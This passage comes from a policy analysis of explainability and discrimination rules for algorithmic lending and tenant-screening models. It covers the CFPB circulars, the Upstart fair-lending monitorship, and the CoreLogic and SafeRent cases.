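The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) was less confident elsewhere in its letter. One of its staff had helped judge the CFPB's October 2020 Tech Sprint, where teams tried to design better adverse action notices. Some projects tried to make algorithmic decisions easier to explain, but NCLC doubted whether they could identify the real reasons for a particular decision, and whether the CFPB would hold creditors responsible for doing so. It concluded that "more guidance and oversight" was necessary.

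This is hard to reconcile with its answer to Question 15. Perhaps NCLC wanted the CFPB to explain how it would enforce the rule, but did not want to invite changes to the rule itself. Lenders were asking for changes.

The Mortgage Bankers Association (2021), which represents more than 2,300 companies in property finance, wanted the agencies to modernise the notice requirements. It argued that AI can find previously unnoticed signs of credit risk, so the true reason for a refusal may seem meaningless to the applicant. It added that a model that keeps learning may give a factor great weight one day and much less later.

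Neither point is a strong reason to relax the rule. The commentary already requires the lender to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its relevance is unclear. A changing model is mainly a record-keeping problem, because the notice concerns the decision the lender made that day. But the association identified a real weakness in the educational purpose. Applicants cannot do much with a reason they do not understand, especially since the lender does not have to explain it.

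The CFPB had tried to reassure lenders by saying in its 2019 fair lending report that the notice rules had "built-in flexibility" compatible with AI. The Mortgage Bankers Association thought this was not enough and asked for new sample notices covering the factors AI systems commonly use. The request was reasonable, but a lender cannot learn from a sample form which factors mattered in a given case.

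The Center for Democracy & Technology also wanted clarification, but for the opposite purpose. It asked the agencies to require explainability through guidance and regulation, and to have lenders tell people, before they applied, which data would be used. Applicants could then correct errors before the lender refused them.

### The two circulars

The CFPB adopted most of NCLC's position in Circular 2022-03. It said that ECOA does not permit a creditor to use a complex algorithm if this prevents the creditor from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

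The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that creditors could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant. For example, if a model penalised someone for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Much of this was already in Regulation B, whose appendix warns creditors against simply ticking the closest factor on the form.

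The two circulars answered NCLC's question about whether lenders must explain AI decisions, but largely left open the agencies' question about approaches. Neither settled which explanation method a lender should use or how closely an approximation must match the model.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It gave no reason specific to either circular. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but both were still on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026, and the CFPB does not appear to have reissued them since.

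Lenders' legal duties have not changed, because the circulars interpreted a statute and regulation that remain in force. Diane Thompson, deputy director of the National Consumer Law Center, said in the center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB’s Withdrawal* that "the law is still the law" and that companies that broke it risked private lawsuits. She added that consumer lawyers could still cite the old guidance for its reasoning.

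In practice the withdrawal probably matters more than this suggests. In the Federal Register notice, the CFPB also said it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. An applicant who receives a plausible but wrong reason is unlikely to discover the mistake, let alone sue over it. The withdrawal also removed the footnote about validating post-hoc explanations, and Regulation B does not mention such methods.

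Advocates were still asking for explanations in November 2026. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC's new AI framework did not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already gives applicants a right to most of this, so the demand reflects the group's doubts about enforcement more than a gap in the statute.

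Colorado will soon require more than the federal rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct any errors. The applicant in the example would then see the job record and the credit history as well as the card balance, and could have an error in the job record corrected even if the lender's method had left that record out of the notice.

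## Models supplied by outside companies

A lender can explain a refusal only if it knows how its model works, and many lenders get their models from another company. In Question 10 of the RFI, the agencies asked about the difficulties of using these third-party models. They noted in the Federal Register that community institutions may be more likely than others to depend on them and may have less insight into how the models work.

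The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) did not answer Question 10, but it expressed its views on outside models when it asked that creditors evaluate their vendors' data and when it described two disputes, over the lending company Upstart and the tenant screening product CrimSAFE. NCLC's main concern was secrecy. Developers guard their models as trade secrets and, when sued, typically ask courts to seal the details. As a result, applicants and researchers cannot tell how a model reaches its results, and the business that uses it may not know either.

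Evaluating the data would solve only part of this problem, because a bank could confirm that all the inputs were accurate and still not know how the vendor's model combined them.

### Upstart and the no-action letters

NCLC described Upstart as a company that makes consumer loans and also sells its underwriting technology to banks, though technically partner banks make the loans. Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that people could apply through its own website or through a "White-Label Channel", in which a bank offers the service under its own name. Upstart's model used more than 1,500 variables, including the school an applicant had attended.

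The law firm that later monitored Upstart explained the process in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021):

1. Each bank sets minimum requirements, such as a credit score, and an applicant must meet those of at least one bank.
2. Upstart's model predicts how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early.
3. A pricing engine turns the prediction into an interest rate.
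4. The applicant gets an offer if the rate is within the limit of a bank whose requirements they meet. Otherwise Upstart declines the application.

The model refuses an applicant when the rate it calculates is above the bank's limit. If the model produces a rate of 28 per cent, a bank with a limit of 25 per cent refuses the applicant, and a bank with a limit of 35 per cent offers an expensive loan. The same model can therefore cause unequal refusals at one bank and unequal prices at another.

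The CFPB gave Upstart no-action letters in 2017 and 2020, stating that it did not intend to take action against the company under ECOA over its model. NCLC called this potentially a "free pass" and complained that the CFPB had relied on Upstart's own test results, submitted confidentially, instead of running its own tests.

The phrase "free pass" was too strong. In the first letter, the CFPB (2017) kept the right to supervise Upstart and to investigate its compliance with the letter's terms. It also announced that Upstart would have to report lending and compliance information regularly. But a company's reports do not replace an independent test, and NCLC's criticism on that point was fair. The arrangement ended in June 2022 at Upstart's request.

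### The test with invented applicants

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit group, published a test of Upstart's prices. KPBS (2020) reported that the group had applied for dozens of loans posing as a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, changing only the school he had attended. According to the group's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more to refinance student debt over five years than a similar graduate of New York University.

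In describing this test, NCLC mistakenly said that Upstart also charged more to people who had attended community colleges. The release from the group that ran the test reports that finding about Wells Fargo, which charged a community college student $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan.

Upstart disputed the test. In *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*, its co-founder, Gu, replied that the company tested its model every quarter on millions of actual applicants, and that data on education and employment consistently reduced bias. Upstart also objected that a single person had applied 26 times over two and a half months, during which his creditworthiness and the model had changed, according to Bloomberg's *Lender Disputes Accusations of Discrimination Based on College*. If so, some of the price differences may reflect the date of the application more than the school. But Upstart did not dispute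 that the Howard applicant would pay more, according to a review, published by Senator Warren's office, of lenders' replies to several senators.

NCLC concluded from the test that borrowers of colour "were charged more than similarly situated white borrowers", but the test compared schools, not borrowers of different races. Suppose attending a historically Black university added two percentage points to the interest rate, and 5 per cent of Black applicants had attended one. This would raise the average rate for Black applicants by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the model's other variables could offset that or make it much worse. The test was a good reason to investigate the model, but it could not show the effect on actual borrowers.

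### What the monitor found

On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement was to last two years from the first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The monitor's team included BLDS, one of the companies that sued over the CFPB's rule in 2026.

Upstart changed its model before the monitor tested it. It began grouping schools by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission test scores, and it adjusted those incomes for minority-serving institutions. For example, graduates might earn $40,000 on average at these institutions and $50,000 at other schools. The model would then treat a minority-serving institution whose graduates earn $44,000, or 10 per cent above its group's average, like another school whose graduates earn $55,000. However, Upstart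 applied this adjustment only where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to the same minority group. The federal threshold for a Hispanic-serving institution is 25 per cent, so many Hispanic-serving institutions would not benefit.

Relman Colfax then measured results for real applicants in the first quarter of 2021. The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants, the firm's threshold for concern. Women were also approved at a lower rate than men, but the ratio was above the threshold. Hispanic applicants did slightly better than white applicants, though later data showed them slightly behind.

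The pricing results gave NCLC less support. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some disparities in interest rates, but all were below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows an average gap of up to 1.8 percentage points if rates typically vary by six points around the average. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) therefore overstated the result by claiming that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

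The monitor did not control for creditworthiness when it measured these gaps, and it stressed that they did not prove a violation. Its findings also do not settle the dispute over the 2020 test, because Upstart had since changed its use of education data. But they suggest that NCLC focused on the wrong issue. NCLC had concentrated on price and accepted that Upstart might approve more borrowers of colour, but the monitor found the clearest disparity in approvals.

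NCLC had also wondered whether a monitor could detect proxies, and Relman Colfax could only partly test for them. It found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its methods could not test the combinations of variables that the model creates internally.

### The dispute over a fairer model

The gap in approvals led the monitor to look for a less discriminatory alternative. It trained many versions of the model with different variables left out, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of them with the existing model.

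| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. They also show a problem specific to outside suppliers. Upstart earns a fee on every loan, so it would gain directly from either alternative, while the banks and investors would bear the losses. Upstart could still suffer later if the banks and investors took their money elsewhere.

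Relman Colfax, the monitor, thought Model 2 would probably have been a viable replacement, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. It therefore recommended a method for judging future alternatives, which caused an impasse.

Suppose the existing model's error varies between 95 and 105 points across samples of borrowers, and an alternative model's error is four points higher on every sample. Upstart would compare the two models sample by sample and conclude that the alternative is reliably worse. The monitor would reply that four points is within the range of performance that Upstart already accepts.

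Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, but a court would have to decide whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor had some evidence that the difference may not matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The experiment was limited because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the variables, and because nobody knows how the applicants Upstart rejected would have repaid.

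In its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, said that Upstart had adopted nearly all its other recommendations, including searching for alternative models whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90. But it warned that if an alternative must exactly match the existing model's accuracy, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing may become "window-dressing". It also accepted that a court might side with Upstart. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026, so the regulation no longer gives unsecured lenders a reason to look for alternatives.

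### CrimSAFE

NCLC's other main example was from rental housing. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo applied to move to a larger flat in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him because CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, had found a criminal record, a shoplifting charge from before the injury. NCLC described the charge as withdrawn, but it was still pending when CrimSAFE found it.

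Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that screening by criminal record had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. In 2021 NCLC could cite an encouraging early ruling, which said that CoreLogic's CrimSAFE turned the review of records into a "yes/no switch". But in 2023, after a ten-day trial, the judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic because the landlord decided whom to accept. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* supported an appeal.

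The appeal failed on 20 February 2026. The Second Circuit held in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) that the Act does not exempt any type of company, so a screening firm can be liable in principle. But the plaintiff must show that the firm directly caused the denial of housing, and the court found that CoreLogic had not done so. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look. It had also hidden the full reports from its leasing staff, although CrimSAFE showed them by default. The court also reversed a small award to Arroyo over access to her son's file and held that the Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue. The standing ruling will make it harder for such groups to bring the test cases NCLC had hoped for.

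CoreLogic said that the landlord made the rental decision, but WinnResidential had told a state agency that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Under the ruling, a vendor can protect itself by offering settings and telling customers to check the results, even if they don't check.

CrimSAFE was also a weak example of the dangers of AI. Judging by the court's description, it mostly filtered records using rules the landlord had selected. The reasoning about causation seems less convincing for a score whose formula only the vendor knows, because the landlord has much less to decide.

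### Tenant scores

In 2022, NCLC, Greater Boston Legal Services and the law firm Cohen Milstein sued SafeRent Solutions in Massachusetts over a score of this kind, on behalf of Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. SafeRent is the new name of the CoreLogic company that sold CrimSAFE. The judge allowed the main fair housing claim to proceed in 2023, and the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation had validated the score. The company settled without admitting liability, so the case set no precedent on whether a vendor's score can cause a denial of housing.

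NCLC thought tenant scores needed more attention than credit scores because no supervisor reviews them and there is no agreed definition of a good tenant. TransUnion's ResidentScore, for example, predicts whether a renter will be evicted or leave without paying within 12 months. But the data may include eviction cases that the tenant won, and in at least 17 states landlords had filed cases against Black tenants at at least twice the rate for white tenants. Renters who ask for their files may receive the underlying records without learning how the software classified them, so they can easily miss an error.

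Tenant screening differs less from credit scoring than NCLC implied, because Regulation B's soundness requirement applies only to credit scores that use age. But NCLC was right about supervision. About 90 per cent of landlords ran credit and criminal checks, according to a 2017 TransUnion survey. Most landlords and screening firms are not banks, so four of the five agencies that NCLC asked for guidance and enforcement (the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the NCUA) have little authority over them. The fifth, the CFPB, can reach more of the market because it supervises the three national credit bureaus, all of which sell tenant screening.

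### House values and advertisements

Lenders also use outside software to value homes. NCLC pointed out that federal law exempted over 80 per cent of home sales, by value, from the requirement to use a licensed or certified appraiser. Errors can cost borrowers money. A $200,000 loan on a $250,000 house is 80 per cent of its value, but if the software values the house at $230,000, the figure rises to 87 per cent and the lender may demand mortgage insurance. Congress had told regulators in 2010 to write quality standards for this software, and NCLC wanted them to include measures of racial bias. The five agencies and the Federal Housing Finance Agency adopted a rule in 2024, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Lenders must have controls to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest and test random samples. The agencies added a fifth requirement,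 compliance with discrimination law. NCLC got only part of what it wanted, because the rule doesn't specify how to measure bias and leaves each lender to obtain what it needs from the vendor.

In advertising, the outside company chooses who sees the lender's offer. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop housing advertisers from targeting people by protected characteristics. Researchers found later that year that its system could still deliver housing advertisements unevenly by race and sex, even when the advertiser chose a broad audience. The system predicts who will respond and shows them the advertisement. NCLC wanted creditors to find out who saw their advertisements and to be responsible for the result even if it was unintended. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a Justice Department lawsuit by agreeing to build a system to reduce these differences for housing advertisements. But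 the CFPB's 2026 rule narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants. The ban now covers statements directed at applicants or prospective applicants that would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Someone who never sees an advertisement has received no statement, so uneven delivery of credit card or car loan offers probably falls outside the ban. The Fair Housing Act still covers advertisements for housing and mortgages.

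### Guidance for banks that buy models

In 2021 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each had their own guidance on outside suppliers. In June 2023 they replaced it with joint guidance, which said that a bank remains responsible for complying with the law when it uses a third party. This supports NCLC's view that a lender cannot blame its vendor. But the guidance covers suppliers in general and does not require banks to test a vendor's model or data for discrimination.

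Banks that buy generative or agentic AI have only general principles to follow, because the April 2026 model risk guidance does not cover these systems. Credit unions are in a weaker position, because the NCUA cannot examine their suppliers.

Relman Colfax had gone further, recommending that supervisors review the testing methods of outside developers as well as lenders, and publish what they learned about which methods work. One supplier may serve many banks, each of which sees only its own applicants, so a regulator examining the supplier could find a pattern that no single bank would notice.

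### Secrecy and public disclosure

Vendors have a reasonable objection to NCLC's request that institutions tell the public as much as possible about their models. A model that took years to develop would lose much of its value if competitors could copy it, and applicants who knew the exact formula might learn to manipulate it. The data also contain personal information. These are serious arguments against publishing everything, but they don't justify keeping a model from a regulator, which can protect confidential material.

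The Upstart agreement was a compromise in which the company gave the monitor, Relman Colfax, access to its data and model, and the monitor wrote a confidential version of its third report for the parties and a shorter one for the public. Relman Colfax thought that many other companies would have refused, and said that protecting Upstart's secrets had made the work much slower. The public reports explain the methods in detail but omit many of the results. Readers know that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60, so they cannot easily judge how much Model 2 would have helped.

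The monitor and all three parties, including Upstart, supported another form of disclosure, in which lenders would report data on individual personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. Mortgage lenders already have to report such data, including the borrower's race and sex, and the government publishes much of it. This reporting would not reveal how a model works, so vendors would have less reason to object, and researchers could look for unequal approvals and prices without the company's permission. The proposal is more practical than NCLC's, though it would probably need legislation and would not help renters.
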